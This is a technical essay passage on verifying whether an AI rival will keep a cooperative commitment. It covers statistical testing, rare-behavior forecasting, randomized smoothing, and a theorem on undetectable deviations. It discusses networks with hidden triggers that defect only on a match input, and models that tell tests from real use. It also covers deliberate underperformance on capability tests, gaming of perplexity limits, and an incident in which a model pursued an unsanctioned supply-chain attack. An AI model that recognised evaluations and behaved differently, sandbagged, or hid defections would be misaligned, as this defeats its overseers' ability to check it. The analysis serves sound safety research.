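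Their largest test used a network that recognizes sketches of dogs and another that generates them, with about 16 million parameters in total. They used VeriFair to check whether the classifier recognized dogs drawn by people outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair returned a negative answer, using 14,000 samples for an error probability of one in 100,000 and 28,000 samples for one in ten billion. The earlier tool they compared it with, which never gives a wrong answer, ran out of time on a network with only 37 parameters.

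The number of samples needed depends heavily on how close the true value is to the threshold. Bastani and colleagues ran VeriFair on a case where the true ratio was about 59%. When they set the threshold at that ratio instead of at 85%, VeriFair had not finished after 96 hours. With the threshold one percentage point higher, it took 84 hours.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, which tests agents whose actions depend on a memory of past events. It estimates what share of the memories an agent could have on reaching a given situation would lead it to do something undesirable. Many combinations of numbers in the network's memory could never occur in practice, so Marzari and Marchesini first train a classifier to recognize the ones that can. RNN-ProVe then draws up to a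 million random memory states, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts the violations among the rest.

In the smallest navigation task, a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, RNN-ProVe estimated that the agent would choose a move leading to a collision from 1.42% of its possible memories. The margin of error was one percentage point, at 99% confidence. An exact method gave 1.44% but took almost four minutes, compared with 0.03 seconds for RNN-ProVe. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method had not finished after 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% there with a margin of 2.61 points, so it could certify only that the rate was below 3.4%. Marzari and Marchesini also tested pairs of agents that had to push a box together. The less reliable agent failed to push at an estimated rate of between 1% and 2%, again with a margin larger than the estimate.

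These margins show a weakness of both tools for certifying rare defections. Each tool bounds the difference between the observed and the true rate, and the number of tests grows with the inverse square of that margin. RNN-ProVe uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 1.8 million tests for a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence. VeriFair's formula, which also allows for stopping at any time, requires about 6.5 million. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs only 2,995 tests with no defections to certify a rate below 0.001, because it accounts for a low count being strong evidence of a low rate. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations need very large samples.

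RNN-ProVe also shows how much the test distribution matters. Without the classifier, the same agent on the 4 × 4 grid appeared to fail 23.87% of the time instead of 1.42%, because most of the random memory states could never occur. The higher figure was accurate for the states sampled, but not for the states the agent could reach. Even with the classifier, the certificate depends on whether the agent's training produced a representative range of memories.

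### Estimating defections too rare to find

If the true defection rate is one in a billion, a million tests will almost certainly find nothing. One solution is to measure how close each input comes to causing a defection. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by measuring each input's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to it with a particular behavior. An input that causes a defection once in 10,000 tries will probably look safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability still shows that the model can defect.

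Jones and colleagues noticed a regular pattern in the largest of these probabilities. Suppose that one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of inputs grows tenfold. If this continues, one input in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 at least 10⁻¹. To forecast, they plot the ten highest values in the test on a scale that makes this pattern a straight line, then fit a line to them and extend it.

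The method assumes that the tail of the distribution, which contains the highest-risk inputs, has the shape statisticians call a Gumbel tail. This shape is common, but a given network may not have it, and a test of 1,000 inputs may not reach far enough into the tail to show it.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous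 kind of error for a verifier.

The results were better in an experiment closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as seeking power. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up the model's role and predicted the highest probability of the misaligned choice. Their predictions were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no tested instructions had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

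The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many inputs as the test, and all the inputs came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. The forecasts also have no stated confidence level, so they are not certificates in the sense used here.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages. Their method, RareTrap, scores each response for severity, keeps the inputs that produced the worst responses and generates similar inputs from them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the inputs, five stages reach events with a probability of one in 100,000. RareTrap could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 runs.

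Both methods need some warning before the behavior appears. Response length can grow gradually, and a model that usually refuses a request may still have a small chance of complying. A network that always defects after one particular phrase, and never otherwise, gives no such warning. Its elicitation probabilities are all zero until a test includes the phrase. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues use to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, requires access to the network's weights.

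### From the test distribution to the match

Even a correct certificate that a network's defection rate is below 0.1% directly bounds the chance of defection in a match only if the match's input is a fresh random draw from the test distribution. In a real match, the input is usually the exact text of the verifier's own program, and the defection rate on that one input can be anything from 0 to 1. If the network makes no random choices, the rate is exactly 0 or 1, and the average over other inputs does not determine which.

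Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability that a model responds harmfully. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models they were testing. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully from less than one in a million to 19%.

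Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. That makes sense when the inputs come from nature, but a rival has a reason to make its network fail on the one input that matters. Bastani and colleagues say their approach cannot verify adversarial properties, because these depend on the worst input, not the average one. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop organized for the US National Science Foundation, also warns that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and are brittle when the inputs change.

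The 95% in the certificate is also not the probability that this rival meets the bound. Suppose that 99 out of 100 rivals submit a network that defects on exactly 0.1% of the test distribution, and the other submits one that never defects. About five of the 99 will pass 2,995 tests by luck, and so will the one that never defects. So about 83% of the networks certified as "below 0.1%" don't meet the bound. To work out how likely a certified rival is to meet it, the verifier needs an estimate of how common such rivals were before testing.

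A small η does not limit the false acceptance rate, a, either. Suppose the test distribution is uniform over the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, and the rival's network defects only on the text that the verifier will use in the match. Three million random tests would include that text with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. The network almost certainly passes, and the certificate that it defects on fewer than one in a million inputs is true. For this rival, a is almost exactly 1, even though η is 0.05.

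## Randomized smoothing: certificates around a single input

Random tests almost never include the verifier's exact text, so a rival's network can defect on that text alone and still pass. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for every input within a certain distance of one the verifier chooses, such as that text. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) to protect image classifiers, which often mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice.

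### From a vote to a radius

Let f be a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and either cooperates or defects. The *smoothed program* g makes many noisy copies of its input, runs f on each and takes the action that f chose most often. The noise is Gaussian, which means that each number in the input changes by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To certify g at an input x, the verifier proceeds as follows:

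1. It runs f on a few noisy copies of x (Cohen and colleagues used 100) to guess the majority action.
2. It runs f on a much larger set of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and counts how often f takes that action.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound p on the probability of that action, using the Clopper–Pearson method.
4. If p is above 1/2, it converts p into a radius. Otherwise it issues no certificate.

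With two possible actions, the formula is

> radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here a normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each out of 255.

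The formula holds because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. After a small move, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so f receives much the same inputs as before. The question is how many votes could change in the worst case. A program that cooperates on a share p of the old cloud does worst if it defects exactly where the move adds the most noisy copies. The ratio of the new density to the old one rises steadily in the direction of the move and doesn't vary in any other direction. The worst program therefore cooperates up to a flat boundary at right angles to the move and defects beyond it. That boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of length r it is closer by r, and the program cooperates with probability

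> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This is above 1/2 exactly when r is smaller than the radius. Any other program with the same p cooperates at least as often.

The argument does not depend on how f works. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise notes that the bounds hold for any model architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any move beyond the radius, some program has the same p but a smoothed version that changes its answer. For an image classifier, such a program is a theoretical worst case, but a hostile rival could submit one on purpose.

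### A worked example

Suppose σ = 0.5 and f cooperates on all 100,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, p is 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81, so the radius is about 1.9.

This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can give at this noise level, even if f cooperates on every input. A million copies would raise it only to about 2.2. If f defected on 1% of the 100,000 copies, the radius would fall to about 1.1. The radius grows in proportion to the noise, but more noise also obscures more of the input.

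The guarantee covers an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but in the match the rival can run only a limited number. At a distance of 1.9, the formula guarantees only that slightly more than half of the copies lead to cooperation, so a vote among 100 copies could easily go against cooperation. At a distance of 1, it guarantees at least 96%, and a vote among 100 copies is practically certain to favor cooperation. Cohen and colleagues let their program abstain when a vote was too close. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

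A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't abstain, so the verifier should leave a margin instead. Within a distance of 1.78, at least 60% of the noisy copies lead to cooperation, and a vote among 1,000 of them leads to defection less than once in a billion matches.

### What the radius adds to a commitment

Smoothing is useful when the verifier knows the match input only approximately, for instance because the input includes a camera image or sensor readings from the day of the match. A verifier that knows the input exactly can run the rival's network on it instead.

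A certificate whose radius covers the match input provides a guarantee that random testing can't. If a rival's smoothed program would defect on that input, its chance of getting such a certificate is at most η, the error probability that the verifier chose (0.1% in the example). This holds however the rival designed its network, because the verifier draws the noise after the rival has handed the network over. A hidden trigger that affects only a tiny region inside the radius doesn't help the rival, because the noisy copies outside that region outvote those inside it.

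Smoothing therefore covers the match itself, the first of the proof's four jobs, and comes close to ruling out false acceptance, the second, but only within the radius. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues point out that guarantees around particular inputs imply nothing about uncertified inputs. They propose a broader property, which holds when the network's outputs for a random pair of nearby inputs are very likely to be close together. But this property is also an average over a distribution, so it has the same weakness as random testing.

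### The rival has to play the smoothed program

The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, not the underlying network f. The network could cooperate on every noisy copy of x and still defect on x itself, since Gaussian noise has zero probability of leaving x unchanged. The rival must therefore commit to the whole procedure, including the noise and the vote, and the verifier needs some assurance that the rival will use that procedure when it plays.

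The procedure requires a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images, with 100,000 copies of each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the method impractical for large models that process both images and text, because each input requires tens to hundreds of thousands of runs. If one decision by a language model costs a cent, a certificate from 100,000 copies costs $1,000, and a match decided by 1,000 copies costs $10. Those prices may be acceptable for a single important agreement, but they are high for routine dealings between AI agents.

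The rival usually has to retrain its network as well. A network trained without noise tends to produce inconsistent outputs on noisy inputs, which lowers p towards 1/2 and the radius towards zero. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that useful certificates typically require training with added noise. The false rejection rate is therefore high for ordinary networks.

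### Smoothing for text

Numerical noise can be added directly to a pixel, but not to a word such as "cooperate". Some methods add it to the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, but Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaptDel* that the resulting guarantees typically don't cover inserting, deleting or replacing even one word. Most smoothing methods for text instead delete or mask words at random and measure distance by the number of words changed.

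Suppose that the smoothed program deletes each word with probability q, and that two texts differ in r replaced words. With probability q^r, all the differing words disappear. What remains of the two texts is then identical, so f does the same thing with both. Replacing r words can therefore lower the probability of cooperation by at most 1 − q^r, and the majority is safe if

> p − (1 − q^r) > 1/2

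Even when p = 1, a certificate requires q^r to be above 1/2, so the program must delete more than half of the words to certify one replacement. Deleting 90% of the words certifies at most six replacements, and certifying ten requires deleting more than 93%.

Huang and colleagues applied this approach to RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards. AdaptDel deletes at least 90% of the words, and more in long texts. The radii below are averages at 95% confidence, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

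| Task | Average words per text | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Average radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Yelp reviews on a five-point scale | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| Judging film reviews as positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Detecting spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Detecting unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

Smoothing barely reduces accuracy when a tenth of the words is enough to classify a text, as with spam. It works much less well for the finer distinctions between Yelp ratings. Working out whether a program will cooperate is probably harder still, because the answer can depend on a single line.

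A second version, which adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text, reached an average radius of 12 words on spam. The median certified region contained at least 10⁷² texts, a negligible share of the roughly 10¹⁰⁷⁰ texts of that length possible with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A verifier could never certify enough inputs to cover every program it might encounter, so it has to know roughly which text the match will involve.

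### Certificates for larger language models

Recent papers report certificates for larger models, but these are less well justified. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) smoothed ChatGPT-3.5 by swapping words for synonyms in 1,000 copies of each input. It reports average radii of 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. However, the method first removes the less informative words and counts the radius only on those that remain. Its formula also multiplies the largest possible shift in the vote by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 assumes that the model won't behave in the worst possible way on copies that contain a changed word, but a hostile rival would design its network to behave that way.

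In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that such certificates can fail badly. They tested three language models that send each word to a few of many specialized subnetworks called experts. They certified inputs using two existing methods at a nominal confidence of 90%, then attacked the models within the certified radius. On short film reviews, the attacks changed the answer for 33% to 39% of the certified inputs.

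The paper attributes the failures to small changes in the text redirecting words to different experts. But the theory of smoothing assumes nothing about what happens inside the model. A more likely cause is that the methods masked only 20% of the words. A changed word then stays in 80% of the copies, so a worst-case bound could not certify even one replacement. The methods could issue certificates only by estimating a smaller shift from samples. The paper's own method, which also certifies the choice of experts, reduced the failure rate on these reviews to between 0% and 12%, but it issued far fewer certificates and relies on similar estimates.

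Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report an average radius of about 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B while keeping 70% of the tokens. Their proof rules out this result because it requires the leading answer's share of the vote to exceed the other answer's by more than 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that no changed token survives. For one changed token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 140% of the vote, which is impossible. The paper states the theorem with a weaker condition, 1 − 2ρ, which the proof doesn't support.

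### Distance between programs

Even a sound certificate for text is unsuitable for a commitment, because it covers nearby texts regardless of what they mean. "Return cooperate" and "return defect" differ by one word. If a rival is certified to cooperate with the first program and everything within one word of it, then it also cooperates with the second and gets 0. A conditional commitment has to respond to such changes, and smoothing removes that response. Inserting "not" into a contract raises the same problem. Conversely, renaming every variable in a program leaves its behavior unchanged but takes it far outside any radius. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

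Cheng and colleagues' method never deletes certain parts of the input, such as the template around a user's message. A verifier could likewise protect the lines of its program that determine its action and let the smoothing delete only comments and formatting. The certificate would then show that the rival ignores small differences in comments and formatting, which is close to what Howard achieved by comparing only the relevant subroutine.

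If the opponent's program is a neural network, its weights are numbers, so Gaussian noise can at least be added to them. But a radius of 1.9 spread evenly over ten billion weights allows each one to change by only 0.000019. Noise with σ = 0.5 would also swamp the weights of a typical language model, most of which are far smaller than 0.5. Reordering the hidden units can move the weights much further than the radius without changing what the network does.

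Smoothing suits inputs with many separate items, none of which should be decisive. *SMSR* (2026) uses it to protect an AI agent's stored memory, and counts altered entries rather than altered words. A rival that based its decision on a long record of the verifier's past conduct might get a meaningful certificate this way, because a few false entries shouldn't change the decision.

### Circular conditions and rechecking

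Smoothing has no counterpart to Löb's theorem, so it doesn't serve the proof's third function, resolving the circular condition. Two programs that each cooperate only after certifying the other never finish, just like two programs that run each other's code. The noise is also a problem, because a program with 90% of its words deleted usually won't run. A rival that decides by running its opponent's code, or by proving something about it, couldn't evaluate most of the noisy copies.

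The fourth job, letting anyone recheck the evidence, is possible but takes a lot of computation. The verifier can repeat the count with new noise, which takes as many runs as the original count. A count supplied by the rival is weak evidence, since the rival could have kept redrawing the noise until the result looked good. If both players want to work from the same evidence, they can agree on the starting value for a random number generator, but they have to pick it after the rival has handed over its network.

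## Changes in behavior that the verifier cannot observe

Random testing and smoothing both leave part of a rival's behavior unobserved. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, inspection achieves nothing, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

### Beliefs in place of code

In an ordinary program game, each program receives its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues replace the code with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. Both players know the finite list of possible programs. A *transparency map* τ determines the belief. If the opponent submits program π, the other player's program receives τ(π). The map represents everything a player can learn about its opponent, perhaps by querying the opponent's model or by knowing which company built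 it.

If τ(π) puts all the probability on π for every π, the result is an ordinary program game. If τ(π) is the same for every π, the programs learn nothing about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. A statistical certificate lies between these extremes, because learning that a network passed 2,995 tests rules out many networks but leaves many others possible.

FairBot has a counterpart in this setting called TauDupocBot, which works as follows:

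1. For each program that the belief considers possible, it searches for a proof of at most k characters that this program cooperates with TauDupocBot.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof.
3. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that Duclaux and colleagues call the *caution* parameter. Otherwise it defects.

Suppose a rival can submit either Honest, which provably cooperates with TauDupocBot, or Impostor, which always defects. The verifier's evidence can't distinguish the two programs, so the verifier assigns 90% probability to Honest and 10% to Impostor whichever one the rival submits. With a caution of 0.8, TauDupocBot cooperates with both. If the rival submits Impostor, the rival gets 3 and the verifier gets 0. The 10% is only the verifier's belief and doesn't limit how often this happens, so a rival that knows the two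 programs look alike will submit Impostor in every match.

TauDupocBot can therefore be exploited, although its proofs are as sound as FairBot's. Unlike FairBot, it proves things about programs that its opponent might be, not about its actual opponent. Each proof also shows only that a program cooperates when it is certain that it faces TauDupocBot. In the match, that program acts on its own belief, which may be less certain, so it could defect.

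### The theorem

A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief its program might receive and every action, there is a substitute program that

- produces the same belief in the opponent as the original, and
- takes that action when it receives that belief.

Impostor is such a substitute for Honest. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria (in which each player submits one definite program) lead to exactly the same actions as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in these equilibria.

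The proof is short. Take any pure program equilibrium, and suppose that the rival's program plays a and the verifier's plays b.

1. Let x be the rival's best action against b.
2. Because the rival has undetectable deviations, it could submit a substitute that plays x and looks the same to the verifier's program.
3. The verifier's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play b.
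4. The switch would therefore give the rival the payoff of x against b. In an equilibrium no switch can gain anything, so a must already be a best action against b.

The same steps apply to the verifier, so each action is a best reply to the other and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game in the program game by submitting programs that ignore their input and always take the equilibrium actions.

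With the payoffs used here, a pair of cooperating programs fails at step 4. The rival's best response to cooperation is to defect, and an undetectable switch to defection raises its payoff from 2 to 3.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any pure equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetectably. By the argument above, that player defects. The other player would get 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, so it defects too, even if its own program is completely transparent. Publishing everything about its own system therefore gains a developer no cooperation while its rival's system remains opaque.

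The definition guarantees only a substitute that takes the desired action on one particular belief, so the theorem doesn't cover players who choose among several programs at random. But if the rival can always find a substitute that looks the same to the verifier and defects whatever belief it receives, choosing programs at random doesn't help either, because the rival gains one point by swapping it in whenever the original would have cooperated, whichever action the verifier takes.

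Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, which states that an extra signal can improve an employment contract only if it reveals something about the worker's conduct that the outcome doesn't. Similarly, even a large amount of information about a rival's program is useless for a commitment if it doesn't vary with what the program will do in the match.

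### Black-box tests and the match

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which the verifier sees only a network's outputs. If the verifier observes the network's behavior on a set of test inputs, the rival can change the network's behavior on any other input without detection. The rival needs only a network that can tell the match from a test, so it doesn't have to know the test inputs in advance. The network might identify the match from the verifier's exact text, the date, the tools connected to the network or signs that money is at stake.

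A verifier that draws its tests at random has some chance of discovering a deviation. *Translucent Players* (2016) models a similar situation, in which a player who intends to cooperate but then decides to deviate believes that the other player will, with some probability, notice and defect too. If that probability is zero, the model reduces to ordinary game theory. The probability is practically zero for a rival whose network defects only on the verifier's exact text, even if the verifier runs a thousand times as many random tests.

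The general problem is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in the test and the inputs in the match. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the network defects form one such set, so

> defection rate in the match ≤ defection rate in the test + δ

This bound can be useful when the shift is accidental. If 95% of match inputs follow the test distribution and 5% are of a new kind, δ is at most 0.05, and a certificate of "below 0.1%" in the test becomes "below 5.1%" in the match. But if the match input is one known text and the test distribution covers 10⁴⁷ texts, δ is almost 1 and the bound is worthless. A hostile rival can make the network behave as badly as the bound allows by having it defect on exactly those inputs that are more common in the match than in the test.

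### Simulations with eight programs

The theorem describes an extreme case. To study intermediate degrees of transparency, Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, the bounded FairBot and CUPOD. The payoffs were 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. They took the outcome of each pairing from their Lean formalization, except for two pairings that depend on the open question about proof length, where they assumed an answer to that question.

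With full transparency, the game has three groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, both always defect and get 0 each. The third has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which the players choose among three programs at random. They cooperate with each other 11 times in 18 and average 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

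Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that score above average become more common. With full transparency, every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. In some, only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a third program that cooperates with both.

They then varied *transparency*, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also varied *caution* across nine values from 0 to 1. Each program cooperated if it assigned a probability at least equal to its caution to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. They tried two kinds of signal. Behavioral signals treat two programs as similar if they act alike against most opponents, and code signals treat them as similar if few edits turn one program's code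 into the other's.

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioral signals and 0.07 for code signals. Both thresholds rose as caution increased above 0.5, and at a caution of 1 both kinds of signal required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

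The result at a caution of 1 is discouraging for a verifier with imperfect evidence, but unsurprising, because a program that requires certainty can't use evidence that falls short of it. The results at lower caution are more hopeful, because cooperation can survive a good deal of uncertainty about who the opponent is, at least among these eight programs.

That restriction matters because the eight simulated programs did not include the kind that a hostile rival would submit. CupodTrollBot, for example, differs from CooperateBot only in defecting against CUPOD. The two would look nearly identical in a behavioral comparison across many opponents, and a CUPOD that relied on that comparison could cooperate with a defector. A rival with a neural network can make such an exception for any opponent it chooses, and Nusrat and Nusrat's planted flaws show that developers can train narrow exceptions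 into networks.

The behavioral signals also came from comparing what programs do against the opponents in the game, including the opponent in the match. A real tester may not be able to include that opponent. In the simulated populations, programs became more or less common, but nobody wrote new ones. A rival developer that knew which signal the verifier used would look for a program that produces a good signal and then defects. Thresholds such as 0.14 therefore can't serve as targets for real systems. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always makes more cooperation possible, since extra information changes what the programs receive as well as what they can detect.

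### Whether models recognize tests

The better a network can tell tests from real use, the more easily it could deviate without detection. Evidence on how well current models can do this is limited. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a test environment for AI agents built to resemble real deployment. The researchers varied the type of activity, the reasons for the research, the agent's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. None of the models they tested could reliably distinguish the resulting records from records of real deployment.

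The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind that work, noted that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that engages in sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model doesn't need to recognize tests perfectly, because it can behave well whenever it is in doubt and defect only when it is sure that the situation is real. This limitation applies to any commitment.

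In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its targets through software they rely on. If a later model attacked less often in a similar test, a verifier couldn't tell from the lower rate alone whether the model had better dispositions or had recognized the test.

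A rival that wants to defect from a commitment can go beyond the natural tendencies of today's models by training its network on labeled examples of tests and real interactions and rewarding it for acting differently in each. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

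### Perplexity as a yardstick for rival labs

That passage comes from a proposal that raises the same problem between companies. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that AI labs agree on common limits, based partly on *perplexity*, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

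Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a sample, so a lower figure means better prediction. The measure applies to a model after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks.

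The labs face a Prisoner's Dilemma if each would gain by exceeding the limit whatever the others do, but all prefer shared restraint to a race. Keeping to the limit is cooperation, exceeding it is defection, and perplexity is the signal. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules on the grounds that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, as a player who cooperates alone would. A lab could defect undetected if it found a way to build a more capable model without lowering perplexity.

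Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, the first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The second is that a lab can easily worsen its figure without weakening the model, for example by adjusting how it trains. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behavior that people didn't intend.

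Kaplan's figures include a close real-world analogue of Honest and Impostor. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These gaps did not require cheating, so a lab could comply fully with such a limit and still rapidly increase its models' capabilities.

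Deliberate gaming is also easy in principle, because a developer can always make a model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter "Z". Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text, but it could be extremely capable. A milder version is enough to evade a limit. If one token in 1,000 contains a "z", and a developer makes the model underestimate the probability of each such token by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, the average loss rises by 100/1,000, or 0.1. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. If his figures are natural logarithms per token, this change would make a model at 0.65 appear to be at 0.75.

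An auditor would quickly notice a missing letter, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler methods. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to train for an objective other than predicting the next token, or to use data that happens to worsen perplexity in a way that is hard to undo.

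Comparisons between labs are difficult even when everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall and one uses 30% more tokens, its loss per token might be 0.70 while the other's is 0.91. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and they are right, because one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. However, that adjustment only corrects accidental differences in measurement, not deliberate ones.

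The measure still has some use despite these objections. A low perplexity is good evidence that a model predicts text well, because it is hard to fake, and a lab that publishes one reveals something about its position. But a limit requires evidence that a model is *not* too capable, and a high perplexity is weak evidence of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though trivial to sabotage on a known dataset. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its weaknesses, because they expect others to notice flagrant gaming and the labs to improve the standard over time.

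The theorem assumes that a rival can deviate undetected and give up nothing to do so. In the payoff table used here, defecting against a cooperator gains one point, so a rival that had to give up more than one point to disguise its defection would do better to cooperate. The disguise requires a greater sacrifice if auditors read the code, retrain the models and compare several measures. Kaplan's claim that worsening the loss requires almost no sacrifice is therefore the most serious of the three objections for a commitment. The measures that Kaplan would add, including overall capability after training and the ability to evade monitoring, would close the gap between GPT-4o and o1. But they depend on tests of the finished model, which could perform badly on purpose if it recognizes the tests.

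### Tests drawn from real use

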